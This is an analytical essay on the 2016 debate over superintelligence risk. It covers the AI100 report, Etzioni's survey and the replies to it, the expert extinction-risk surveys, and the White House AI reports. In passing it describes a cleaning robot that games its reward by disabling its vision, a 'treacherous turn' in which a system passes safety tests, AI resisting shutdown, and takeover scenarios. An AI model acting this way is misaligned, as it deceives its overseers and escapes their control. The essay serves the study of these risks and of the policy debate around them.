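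In the first paragraph of the overview, the panel dropped the time limit. It contrasted real AI with the AI in films, and saw "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". If superhuman machines are impossible, nobody has to worry about controlling them, so this claim would settle the dispute. It is also by far the hardest to defend, because it covers everything engineers might ever build, and the panel gave no argument for it. A generous reader could take the sentence to refer only to a "race" of film robots, not to superintelligence in general. But the panel did not draw that distinction, and few readers who remembered Hawking's warning would have drawn it.

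The claim also fits badly with the panel's own account of intelligence a few pages later. The panel wrote that a calculator and a human brain differ in "scale, speed, degree of autonomy, and generality", not in kind. It also noted that machines already outdid people at some tasks, such as scheduling thousands of flights at an airport. If the brain is one point on a scale, the claim that machines could never get past it needs a reason, and the panel did not suggest one.

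Two other passages come closer to an argument. The panel stressed that each AI system did a particular task and took years of "careful, unique construction". This was true of the AI of 2016, and a fair basis for a forecast about the next few years, but it doesn't show that researchers would never find more general methods. The panel also expected AI to advance gradually, without "sudden, unexpected jumps in the techniques themselves". If so, people would have time to adapt, and an intelligence explosion would be unlikely. But the panel immediately allowed that small improvements in techniques, computing power or data could occasionally lead to "novel, game-changing applications". (AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol between the panel's two meetings.)

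The 2016 report was in one respect more dismissive than the 2009 findings. The 2009 panel had thought a loss of control unlikely but still asked for research into it. Although AI progress had sped up since then, the 2016 panel suggested that superhuman machines were probably impossible and did not propose any research into the question.

Horvitz was more careful when he presented the project that December. His slides, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2016), quoted the statements about an imminent threat and about machines with long-term goals under the heading 'On Concerns with "Rise of the Machines"', but not the one about superhuman robots. His summary of the 2009 findings had also become less one-sided, listing "differences" of opinion over superintelligence and a need to study how to control the behaviour of AI systems.

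### Advice on research and regulation

The panel had studied its policy questions much more closely, and it made three specific recommendations. It wanted all levels of government to acquire expertise in AI, because officials without it might block a promising system or approve a dangerous one on a company's word. It also recommended removing obstacles to research on fairness, security, privacy and social effects. For example, it was unclear whether American computer-crime and copyright laws allowed academics and journalists to take apart and examine a company's AI system. Finally, it called for more public and private funding for interdisciplinary studies of AI's effects on society, in which it thought the country was "underinvesting". The panel mentioned safety as something to study, but none of its recommendations was about the control problem.

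The panel took job losses, bias and the loss of privacy seriously, though Atkinson had listed all three among his myths. It warned that police might use predictive software to monitor innocent people, and that AI could concentrate wealth and power in a few hands. It expected AI to replace tasks more often than whole jobs in the near term, but it also considered a later economy in which AI produced much of the wealth. The panel wrote that it was "not too soon for social debate" about how to share that wealth. Russell and Muehlhauser wanted people to take the same attitude to the control problem.

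On regulation, the panel sounded more like ITIF. People remembered the phrase "a tragic mistake", which the panel applied to three different things. In the main text of the overview, the mistake is "inappropriate regulatory activity", and in the margin of the same page it is "poorly informed regulation that stifles innovation". Both claims are hard to dispute, since nobody advocates inappropriate or poorly informed rules. In the policy chapter, the mistake is public opposition to useful technologies, which misunderstanding could fuel "against a background of scare-mongering". This repeats the argument that alarm itself does harm, and is the version that most directly blames the people giving warnings, though the panel named none of them.

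In the executive summary, the panel wrote that if society approaches AI mainly with fear, the resulting missteps will slow its development or "drive it underground", and so hold up work on making it safe. Atkinson had worried about lost growth and cures. The panel suggested that alarm could also make AI less safe, which should trouble anyone who gives warnings for safety's sake. This could happen if, for example, strict rules in one country pushed research to places with fewer precautions. But the panel offered no example of fear having this effect on AI, and the best-known warnings of the time had brought new money into safety research.

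The panel preferred rules suited to each industry. It thought attempts to regulate "AI" in general were misguided, because AI has no clear definition and its risks differ so much from one field to another. At least 16 American agencies already oversaw parts of the economy that used AI. The panel also drew on a study of privacy law, which found that detailed rules in countries such as Spain and France had encouraged companies to aim only at avoiding fines. Broader duties in the United States and Germany, with demanding transparency requirements and real enforcement, had led companies to protect privacy more actively. The panel's position was considerably firmer than ITIF's advice to deal with risks "if and when they arise".

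Industry-specific rules make sense for a self-driving car or a program that reads X-rays. They would work less well for general AI, which could be used in every industry at once. The panel could ignore that difficulty because it assumed no such system was near.

### "Bro, not your foe"

*MIT Technology Review* reported on the study the day it came out, under the headline "AI Wants to Be Your Bro, Not Your Foe". The article, which gotcha!'s *Artificial intelligence wants to be your bro, not your foe* reprints, opens by calling the odds of AI enslaving or eliminating humankind "within the next decade or so" thankfully slim. The headline omits this time limit, and a reader could easily conclude that experts had found no threat at all. Georgia Tech, which employed Ronald Arkin, one of the outside experts in the article, shared the link in its own *AI Wants to Be Your Bro, Not Your Foe* (2016).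 The one-sentence summary there credits the Stanford report with "dispelling many of the doomsday prophecies often portrayed by pop culture", also without a time limit.

Other outlets also focused on killer robots. Digital Trends' *Stanford study concludes next generation of robots won’t try to kill us* turned a judgement about imminent danger into a claim about what robots will try to do, limited only by the words "next generation". Digital Trends told readers that they could forget about robot attacks, "at least anytime soon". SiliconANGLE's *It’s the end of the world as we know it* (2016), whose headline ended with "and AI feels fine", opened with a speech from *The Terminator*. Quartz's *Not even brightest minds in artificial intelligence can tell you* instead led with the experts' uncertainty and recommended the report to policymakers.

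Longer commentaries also focused on the passage about an imminent threat. Wladawsky-Berger (2016), on a technology blog, quoted it as the report's "key finding". Grosz and Stone evidently disagreed, since they left it out of their own selection of the report's most important messages, which covers bias, jobs, trust, regulation and the need for research.

The panel shared the blame with journalists for the emphasis. Its overview opened by contrasting AI with frightening films, and some members encouraged the comparison. Stone told *Digital Trends* that people worried about robots suddenly and "spontaneously" doing things nobody wanted. Etzioni told *MIT Technology Review* that "the fearmongering is not based on any data". He was right in the sense that nobody had observed a superintelligence, but for the same reason the panel had no data showing that superhuman machines were impossible. Arkin,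 who had sat on ITIF's panel the year before, welcomed a change from the "so-called experts of doom".

### Tegmark's and Russell's replies

*MIT Technology Review* also asked Tegmark and Russell for comment. Both were milder than they had been with ITIF, and each agreed with part of the report. Tegmark accepted what the panel had written about AI's opportunities, but thought it might have dismissed risks from unforeseen technological shifts too hastily. He called the claim that superhuman robots are probably impossible "controversial", and added that some AI researchers considered it "too pessimistic" about what AI could achieve.

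Russell, who had just announced a new research centre on the control problem at Berkeley, agreed outright that AI was not an imminent threat. He rejected the conclusion that "there is no long-term risk", which he thought the panel implied when it dismissed people with long-term concerns. The panel had good grounds for its judgement about the near future, but the report's main weakness is that it let readers extend that judgement to a period the panel had not studied.

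Russell was harsher later in his book *Human Compatible*, in a passage that appears in IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He wrote that, to his knowledge, serious AI researchers had never before said publicly that human-level or superhuman AI was impossible. He compared the panel to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure, and complained that it had given "no arguments or evidence whatever" for such a reversal. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) also quoted the comparison, which helped make the panel's careless sentence the most notorious part of its long report.

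Russell was right that the panel had not argued for its claim, and the comparison is fair as far as it concerns the field's ambitions. But he overstated the panel's claim, which included the word "probably" and was about superhuman robots, not human-level machines. It is also doubtful that all 17 members had considered the sentence as a scientific judgement, given how little of their work concerned the question.

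### The 2018 retrospective

Two years after publication, Grosz and Stone explained that the panel had deliberately given little weight to positions it considered "excessively optimistic or pessimistic" because it wanted a balanced and sober assessment from people at the centre of the field. They did not identify these positions, but the pessimistic ones presumably included warnings that AI might end the human race.

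Setting extreme views aside is a sensible way to write about hospitals in 2030, since the extreme forecasts in the press mostly came from people who knew less than the panel did. But it is a poor way to find out whether a catastrophe is possible, because an extreme position can still be correct. To know whether Bostrom's pessimism was excessive, the panel would have had to examine his argument. It could hardly present the lack of any cause for concern as a finding when it had excluded such views from the start.

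Grosz and Stone did give a reason for doubting that general AI was close. They wrote that people who see a computer drive a car tend to assume it could also learn to fold laundry, but that the two jobs need very different algorithms. Brooks made the same point. They then wrote that general-purpose AI "remains science fiction". That describes the technology of 2018 and, unlike the sentence about superhuman robots, does not rule anything out for the future.

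They also acknowledged that the committee, in its hurry, had recruited a panel less varied in geography and discipline than it wanted, as some readers had complained. According to The Brown Daily Herald's *AI100 report hones in on latest social ethical issues around artificial intelligence* (2021), about half of the next panel had expertise in social issues rather than a technical computer science background. More social scientists would not necessarily have filled the gap in the 2016 report, because the missing question, how far AI could go, was a technical one. Etzioni put a version of that question to other AI experts within weeks of the report's publication.

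## Oren Etzioni's survey of AI experts and the reply to it

On 20 September 2016, less than three weeks after the AI100 report came out, Etzioni published an article in *MIT Technology Review* titled "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He blamed Bostrom for much of the alarming news coverage. He also complained that Bostrom's main evidence about when human-level AI would arrive came from surveys of AI researchers, and responded with his own survey.

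### One question and 80 answers

Etzioni had collected his data in March. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), AAAI sent an anonymous questionnaire on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, who have long records of significant work in AI. For its single question, the fellows read Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and chose when they thought "we will achieve" it. Eighty fellows (41%) answered.

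| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Of the 80 fellows, 74 (92.5%) did not expect superintelligence within 25 years, which sounds reassuring, but 60 (75%) expected it eventually. Most of the fellows in both totals are the 54 who expected it in more than 25 years, an answer that could mean 26 years or a thousand.

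Neither figure measures belief in a threat, because a fellow could expect superintelligence in 2035 and be sure it would be harmless, or expect it much later and still fear it. Only the answer "never" bears on the danger, so the most Etzioni's data show about the threat is that a quarter of the respondents had grounds to dismiss it.

The fellows also had no way to express uncertainty. A fellow who saw a 30% chance of superintelligence by 2041 would have chosen "more than 25 years", though a 30% chance of something that might be catastrophic is a good reason to worry.

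Etzioni got from the dates to his headline by calling 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon". This repeats the distance argument, with the authority of 80 eminent researchers behind it. But they had told him only that superintelligence was distant, and he inferred from this that it was not a threat.

Etzioni was more careful in interviews. He told Inverse that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" on a scale of 50 or 100 years, but neither urgent nor imminent. In Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, he said that AI had a long way to go before people should worry about turning the world over to machines. Bostrom could have accepted much of that. But the headline of Etzioni's article spread more widely than these qualifications. A year later, *the fearless side of the great debate* (2017), a post on an AI ethics blog, cited the article as evidence that most mainstream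 AI researchers thought the "doomsday concerns" unfounded. BioEdge introduced the survey by asking readers whether they would live long enough to be enslaved by a superintelligent AI, which combined the question of when such AI might arrive with the question of whether it would be dangerous.

### Dafoe and Russell's reply

The magazine published a reply by Dafoe and Russell at the start of November. Russell was one of the 80 respondents and had answered "more than 25 years". Etzioni had used that answer as evidence that experts like Russell saw no threat.

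Dafoe and Russell objected mainly that Etzioni had not asked the question in his headline. The article's subtitle promised the opinion of "the people who should really know" about whether AI threatens humanity, but Etzioni had not asked anybody about that. They pointed out that he could just as easily have written the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable". (That would have been a stretch too, since people can expect a thing without thinking it inevitable.)

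They also denied that we can ignore a danger because it is distant. By that reasoning, they wrote, we should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change and scold anyone who brings them up. The comparison works against the claim that 25 years is simply too far off to matter. It is weaker against the view that early work would be wasted, because climate scientists in 2016 could measure the process that worried them, while nobody could examine a superintelligence.

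Etzioni had added that gloomy predictions often leave out AI's benefits, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell called this nonsense. They argued that an engineer who studies how a nuclear power station might melt down is not overlooking cheap electricity, and that Bostrom himself expected wonderful results if people managed to control AI. Their reply seems right to me about safety research, but an opponent of slowing AI down could still fairly point to the benefits lost through delay.

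As an example of mistaken expert doubt, they cited the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933. Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The example shows that an expert's confidence about the far future can be very unreliable, which is a problem for an argument that relies on a poll of experts. But we can't judge from one mistake how often eminent sceptics are wrong, and plenty of predicted technologies never arrived.

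### What Bostrom had asked

Unlike Etzioni, Bostrom had asked researchers about harm. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to people who had attended a conference on the philosophy of AI or one of two on general AI, to members of the Greek AI association, and to 100 of the most-cited AI researchers (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). Of the 549 people invited, 170 (31%) answered.

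Respondents had to assume that machines would one day be able to do most human jobs, and then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. On average they gave a combined 31% to the two bad outcomes, including 18% to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The most-cited researchers were less pessimistic, averaging 21% and 8%, but even 8% for existential catastrophe is hard to reconcile with Etzioni's headline.

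The sample also had problems. People who had attended conferences organised or hosted by Müller and Bostrom supplied 115 of the 170 answers. Those from the general AI conferences were the most worried group, putting the probability of catastrophe at 24%. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused to take part, calling the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied to find out whether other sceptics had stayed away, but got only three more answers, too few to tell.

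Dafoe and Russell relied on the most-cited group in Müller and Bostrom's survey. They wrote that more than half of its respondents saw at least a 15% chance of a bad outcome. Müller and Bostrom's paper gives the averages but not this share. Dafoe and Russell did not mention that only 29 of the 100 people in the group had answered, so "more than half" could be as few as 15 people. Etzioni had heard from 80 senior researchers, with a higher response rate, so his sample was arguably better for the question of when superintelligence would arrive.

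The two surveys agree on that question anyway. The median most-cited researcher gave a 50% chance of human-level machines by 2050, 34 years after Etzioni sent out his question, and a 50% chance that superintelligence would follow within another 30 years. Anyone with those views would have answered "more than 25 years" to Etzioni's question.

### Etzioni's response

Etzioni replied on 2 November with a short note listing three points of agreement. He apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He had already apologised to Bostrom by email, and Bostrom had accepted. He also agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. Finally, he thought scientists should judge statements about AI risk by data, and said his article had offered some "unique" data.

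Etzioni did not answer the main objection, that his data were about something else. He said "time will tell" about the remaining differences.

### Surveys that asked about extinction

Other researchers soon asked much larger groups the missing question. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, led a survey in 2016, the same year as Etzioni's, and repeated it in 2022 and 2023. The 2023 survey, the best known of the three, received answers from 2,778 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

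The team asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and randomly gave each person one of three versions of the question.

| Cause and period in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
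| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. In a separate question, almost all respondents estimated the chance that machines better than people at every task would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as human extinction. The median was again 5%, as in 2016, and 58% gave at least 5%.

Most of these respondents (68%) thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but almost half of those optimists still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. Some answers seemed to support Etzioni's view. About 55% thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. A majority (54%) called the control problem, as Russell had described it, very important or among the most important problems in the field, but respondents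 did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems.

So the 2016 headline was wrong about the typical researcher, at least among those who answer surveys. The typical respondent thought AI would probably turn out well, but also saw about a 5% chance of a disaster on the scale of extinction.

### Objections about who answered and what they meant

Only 15% of the researchers who received Grace's invitation took part. If worried people were keener to answer, the results exaggerate the worry. Surveys of volunteers can be skewed in this way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how people at a Harvard event on the subject answered nearly the same question. Their median answer before the event was around 50%, ten times the researchers' figure, and the organisers thought self-selection was part of the reason.

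In AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the method, Grace argues that this did not happen to her survey on any large scale. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", respondents received $50, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. The best evidence is that the median was also 5% among people who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, since they had no obvious reason to join a survey to sound the alarm.

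Suppose that every researcher who ignored the invitation would have answered zero. Under that extreme assumption, most experts would see no threat, but the 58% of respondents who gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome would still amount to more than 1,500 published AI researchers, or roughly one in twelve of everyone the team reached.

I find the objections about wording more serious. The question covers "disempowerment" as well as extinction, and Grace acknowledges that many respondents may not have meant literal extinction. The answers also don't fit together well. Losing control of AI is only one way it could cause such a disaster, so that cannot be more likely than disaster from AI in general, yet its median was twice as high. Respondents also gave a 50% chance that machines would beat people at every task by 2047, but didn't give the same chance of machines being able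 to do every *occupation* until 2116. Slate Star Codex, writing about an earlier expert survey, concluded that AI researchers "are really unsure".

Estimates of small probabilities are especially sensitive to how people are asked for them. In the 2025 journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates who first read examples of very unlikely events, such as a fatal lightning strike, gave estimates of AI risk almost a million times lower than other graduates did. Grace doubts that her respondents made this kind of error, because someone who means one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%.

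Other surveys have produced lower figures. The journal version lists a 2019 survey in which machine-learning researchers gave a median of 2% for an extremely bad outcome. In a 2022 forecasting study, AI experts gave a median of 3% for human extinction from AI by 2100, while "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events, gave 0.38%. The 2022 estimates cover only extinction by 2100, which explains some of the difference from the higher figures but probably not all of it.

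Newer evidence is more about policy than probability. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, only 35% of Grace's respondents preferred slower progress, though the questions were different. The 2023 figures are still the usual reference point for extinction risk. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* compared them with the answers of 241 AI models to the same question. The models learned from human writing, so their estimate is hardly independent.

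### Expert opinion as an argument

Others had argued from expert opinion before Etzioni. Muehlhauser opened his case for concern, in a 2014 article for the World Economic Forum, with a survey of top-cited AI scientists, who expected human-level machines this century and superintelligence within a few decades of that. Experts had also disagreed about the risk for decades. Müller and Bostrom mention a poll from the early 1970s that asked 67 British and American computer scientists about a "takeover" by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

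The claim that experts don't consider AI a danger is easy to test, and it is false. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* had listed researchers who took the danger seriously, including David McAllester, an AAAI fellow like those Etzioni polled. But such a list shows only that these researchers exist, not how common their view is. Similarly, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed Pacing the Frontier (2026), which asked the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research, but the signatures don't show what share of their colleagues agreed.

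Whether superintelligence would be dangerous is a separate question that a poll can't settle. AI researchers know how AI systems work, but Grace and colleagues stress that these researchers are not expert forecasters, and only about 10% of the 2023 respondents had taken a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their answers give good reason to investigate the risk, though they are weak evidence for any exact number.

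In a later *MIT Technology Review* piece, summarised in the forum post *new article from oren etzioni*, Etzioni suggested watching the technology instead. He proposed several "canaries", early signs that general AI was coming, including fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and programs that formulate their own learning problems. A machine that passed the full Turing test, by convincing people in conversation that it was human, would come too late to serve as a warning. Etzioni thus accepted that people would need time to prepare. His canaries would give them enough time only if the work on controlling AI took less time than the remaining progress towards general AI, and Muehlhauser had expected that work to take decades.

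## Barack Obama and the White House reports of 2016

President Barack Obama also suggested watching for early signs of general AI, some years before Etzioni proposed his canaries. Obama guest-edited the November 2016 issue of *Wired* and, according to MIT News, chose Joi Ito, director of the MIT Media Lab, for a conversation about AI. The magazine published it online on 12 October, the date of the White House's main report on AI.

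### The conversation in *Wired*

Obama distinguished "generalized" from "specialized" AI, his terms for general and narrow AI. In science fiction, he said, computers become smarter than people, decide that people are not very useful, and either drug them to keep them happy or trap them in the Matrix. Crosbie's *Obama Reassures USA* reports that Obama had gathered from his science advisers that "we're still a reasonably long way away from that". He still thought the possibility worth considering because it stretches the imagination and raises questions about choice that also apply to specialized AI.

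The drugging closely resembles Bostrom's example of the electrodes in the sponsor's brain. But Obama's machines act out of contempt for people, whereas Bostrom's is following its engineers' instruction to make the sponsor happy. Like Atkinson, Obama was describing a hostile machine, which is easier to dismiss as science fiction than Bostrom's.

Obama took the people giving the warnings seriously. He mentioned having spoken to "folks like Elon Musk", and saw "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that would show general intelligence approaching. He thought it might take three decades, or five, or never come, and that "our kids, or our grandkids" would be able to see it coming and figure it out. This assumes the warning signs would appear early enough for them to solve the control problem.

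Obama had more immediate worries. ETCentric's *President Obama and MIT Media Lab Director Talk Future of AI* quotes his directive to his national security team, "don't worry as much yet about machines taking over the world". He wanted the team to worry about hostile groups breaking into computer systems, which he considered an extension of its existing cybersecurity work. Boing Boing (2016) quotes him as saying that most people were thinking about whether a machine would take their job, not about the singularity (the moment when machines rapidly surpass human intelligence). He was fairly optimistic that new jobs would appear, though he feared that AI would hold down the wages of low-skilled workers.

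Obama wanted the government to start with "a relatively light touch" and to get more involved as the technology matured. But he wanted it to spend much more on AI. The space programme had once cost half a percent of national income, which would be $80 billion a year in 2016, and he guessed the government was spending less than a billion on AI.

Ito was concerned that the people building AI were mostly young white men who were more comfortable with computers than with people. He said many of them hoped general AI would make "messy stuff like politics and society" unnecessary. Ito wanted society to decide which values went into the machines. Obama took up Ito's example of a self-driving car that can avoid a pedestrian only by hitting a wall and killing its passenger, and asked who should set the rule.

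### Five workshops and 161 responses

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president, held five public workshops on AI with universities and other partners between 24 May and 7 July 2016. More than 2,000 people attended. The office also asked the public for written comments and received 161 responses.

One workshop, held in Pittsburgh on 28 June, was about safety and control. Dario Amodei, the first author of a new paper, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and later a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke there. The paper uses the example of a cleaning robot whose designers reward it for seeing no mess. The robot might switch off its vision, or cover the mess with something it can't see through. This is the same kind of failure as in Bostrom's example of the project's sponsor, but on a scale that engineers could already study.

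The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a selection of the written comments in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). Some repeated the critics' arguments. The US Chamber of Commerce made the tool argument, writing that AI "operates within the parameters that humans permit" and that fears of rogue AI assume machines can become sentient. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, thought doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". (IBM also sent a submission, which comes up in the next section.)

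In MIRI's submission, Nate Soares answered the point about sentience. He wrote that researchers worried that machines would pursue their programmed goals "all too well" when those goals differed from what people had intended, not that machines would wake up and rebel. Bostrom's institute proposed four research topics that it considered ready for funding, including interruptibility, or how to ensure that a learning system has no incentive to stop people from switching it off.

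The two sides overlapped on policy. AAAI wrote that most of its field was sceptical about superintelligence and that false fears should not hold back research. But it also called research on safer AI "urgently needed" and asked the government to consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings, so that people could keep control of them. MIRI, by contrast, advised against "broad regulatory interventions". One of the gloomiest remarks came from a Boeing employee, who wrote that general AI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences".

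### Furman on jobs

Jason Furman, the chairman of Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, spoke at the last workshop, in New York on 7 July. He said his biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it. The past decade had brought substantial innovation in robotics and AI, but productivity growth would not pick up unless innovation became much faster. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the White House's main report, quotes the speech in support of more federal money for research. It also cites a study of 17 countries, which found that robots had added about 0.4 percentage points a year to economic growth between 1993 and 2007.

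The analysis by Furman's council suggested that automation would do the most damage to low-wage jobs and could widen the pay gap between more and less educated workers. Furman's remark sounds dismissive of fears about jobs, but it is compatible with this analysis, since a technology can make a country richer while making some of its workers poorer.

The White House published a second report, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, in December 2016. When announcing it, the administration said it expected automation to disrupt the livelihoods of millions of Americans. The White House wrote in the report that "aggressive policy action" would be needed to help them. Atkinson had put job losses on his list of myths six months earlier. The administration agreed with him that AI was good for growth, but not that fears about jobs were groundless.

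### The passage on general AI

The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the executive branch, discussed superintelligence in about half a page of its October report. It began by arguing that general AI was far off, writing that a "broad chasm" separated it from narrow AI and that private-sector experts agreed it "will not be achieved for at least decades". In a cover letter, Obama's science adviser and his chief technology officer were more specific, calling it "very unlikely" that machines would match or exceed people's broad intelligence within 20 years.

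The council had reason to be cautious about bold predictions. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that computers would beat people at chess within ten years, but it took 40. Some of the council's other evidence, however, undermines its forecast. One footnote gives the range of expert opinion as 2030, then only 14 years away, to centuries away. Another footnote cites a large review that found technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips.

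The council also cited Müller and Bostrom's survey, in which half the respondents gave at least even odds of human-level AI by 2040. Those odds are hard to reconcile with the council's prediction that it was "very unlikely" by 2036. The council fairly called the survey's predictions highly uncertain, but it had no better evidence for its own.

The council accurately summarised the argument that an intelligence explosion could end in human extinction, but called this a "dystopian vision". It contrasted this with "a more positive view" held by many researchers, in which AI systems act as helpers and teammates and "are designed to operate safely and ethically". The two views do not really conflict, because Bostrom and Russell also wanted such helpers, and the control problem is how to design them.

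In the sentence that people quoted, the council concluded that long-term worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", because it believed that the right policies for the near to medium term were "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears were justified. It argued that the best preparation for speculative risks was to work on present problems of security, privacy and safety while also funding research on more advanced AI and how to manage it. It accepted that prudence required some attention to harmful superintelligence, but did not want it to be "the main driver of public policy for AI".

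### Would the policies be the same?

This argument is better than most others in the dispute because it doesn't require anyone to know whether the fears are true. If the same action makes sense today under two theories about the future, a government can take it before anyone knows which theory is right.

In 2016 the two sets of policies overlapped a great deal. A government would want secure software, officials who understood AI, and careful tests before judges used a program to decide on bail, whether it was sure that superintelligence would be dangerous or sure that it never would be. The best evidence for the council's claim is the reaction of the people who feared superintelligence most. MIRI called the report "very promising" and its recommendations on general AI "reasonable". FLI's submission asked for more money for safety research, and its published motto was that people should speed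 up the growth of their wisdom in managing technology, not impede the technology.

However, the two sets of policies agreed partly because the council put research on long-term challenges in both. A government that knew the fears were groundless would have no reason to fund research into controlling a superintelligence. The US government didn't know, so the research made sense, but the right budget depended on how likely the danger was. A few grants would be generous if the chance were one in a billion, while spending billions would be reasonable at Soares's five percent. The council recommended a steady increase in AI research, especially basic and long-term research, and asked AI and safety professionals to develop "AI safety engineering", but it didn't specify how much money should go to the control problem.

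The two sets of views also differ on how fast AI should advance. If the fears are groundless, Furman's wish for much faster innovation has few drawbacks beyond its effects on workers. If they are justified, a general increase in AI research brings the danger closer unless research on control grows even faster. The federal government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, and the council wanted that to rise. This disagreement stayed hidden because hardly anyone in the debate was then proposing to slow AI down.

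Practice on present risks may also fail to teach a government everything it would need later. Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, told the Pittsburgh workshop that the most effective protection against unintended results was extensive testing, which meant listing the bad outcomes and then writing specialised tests to rule them out. The council's example was a photo-captioning program that had labelled some dark-skinned faces as gorillas, an error that better tests could have caught. But a system heading for Bostrom's "treacherous turn" would pass such tests. Andrew Critch of MIRI wrote in his response to the White House that nobody should approach superintelligence with the try-it-and-see methods that suited the machine learning of the time.

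The council's main safeguard was to watch for progress. It recommended that a group of officials monitor AI and report on milestones to senior members of the administration, and that companies keep the government informed. Researchers at the workshops had suggested three kinds of milestone:

- **Broader tasks**, such as a robot that does the full range of routine housework as well as a person.
- **A single method** that works on problems for which researchers previously needed several.
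- **Particular technical advances**, above all transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned on one task to another. A program trained to translate English into Spanish might then quickly learn to write poetry in Russian.

The council foresaw that competition might weaken this plan by making companies more secretive. It had no remedy, since its recommendation to industry was voluntary. It also proposed no action when a milestone was reached, beyond reporting it. Someone who considered the fears justified would want to decide in advance how the government should respond to a milestone, and to give it the legal power to find out whether one had been reached. Both can take years, so they belong among the near-term policies.

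The council's claim was roughly true of the proposals under discussion in 2016, but it depends on general AI being decades away. As general AI gets closer, the government has to decide whether a company may build or release a particular system, and that decision depends heavily on whether the fears are justified. Obama had said that the government should regulate more as technology matured, and his position has since moved that way. In the Obama Foundation's *President Obama calls for public oversight of AI, warns of disruption ahead*, he asks for "some public regulatory structure" and lists safeguards for AI agents among the urgent issues. His stated reasons are mostly about jobs, misinformation and the power of private companies, and do not include superintelligence.

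### Redirection and its reception

The White House redirected the concern more than it dismissed it. Unlike the AI100 panel six weeks earlier, the council treated superintelligence as possible, wanted research on it, and asked officials to watch for it. But it argued that the government should spend most of its effort on existing problems.

The headlines left out much of this. Mlot (2016), in *White House*, reported the story under a headline that told readers not to worry about killer robots, and Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* (2016) highlighted the sentence about "little impact". Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, criticized the report from the other direction, mocking the council for repeating a comparison between the promise of AI and that of mobile computing. He suggested that the evolution of the human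 brain was a better comparison. Hibbard suspected that the officials knew better and did not want to alarm the public, but he was guessing at their motives.

### The argument that long-term fears distract

Other critics thought the public should worry more about AI, but about different problems. The Microsoft researcher Kate Crawford wrote in a June 2016 New York Times essay, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, that warnings from Musk and Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars and many conferences. She called this concern "a distraction from the very real problems" of AI, such as software that discriminates by race or sex. She wrote that the loudest voices in the debate were affluent white men, for whom the biggest threat was perhaps a machine at the top of the food chain, but that for people who already faced bias, "the threats are here".

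Crawford made the case again that October in *Nature*, with Ryan Calo, a law professor who had sat on the AI100 panel. Both had helped to organise the White House workshops. Crawford and Calo (2016) argued that hospitals, courts and employers were already using AI systems, though researchers had no agreed way to measure their lasting effects on people. They cited an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into software that judges used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. The software was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag black defendants as white ones. They also criticised the popular puzzle about whom a self-driving car should hit, which had interested Obama and Ito. They wrote that it offered no help with questions such as how safe the car must be before it goes on the road, or whether the money would be better spent on public transport.

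Their evidence of present harm is strong, and it contradicts Atkinson, who had called bias a myth. The claim that fear of superintelligence *caused* the neglect is harder to support. Musk gave his $10 million because he feared advanced AI, and nothing suggests he would otherwise have spent it on studying bias in courts. It is more plausible that the fear drew attention away from present harms in newspapers, which have limited space. The effect is hard to find at the White House, where the council gave superintelligence a few paragraphs and fairness and safety a whole chapter, in which it discussed the same ProPublica investigation.

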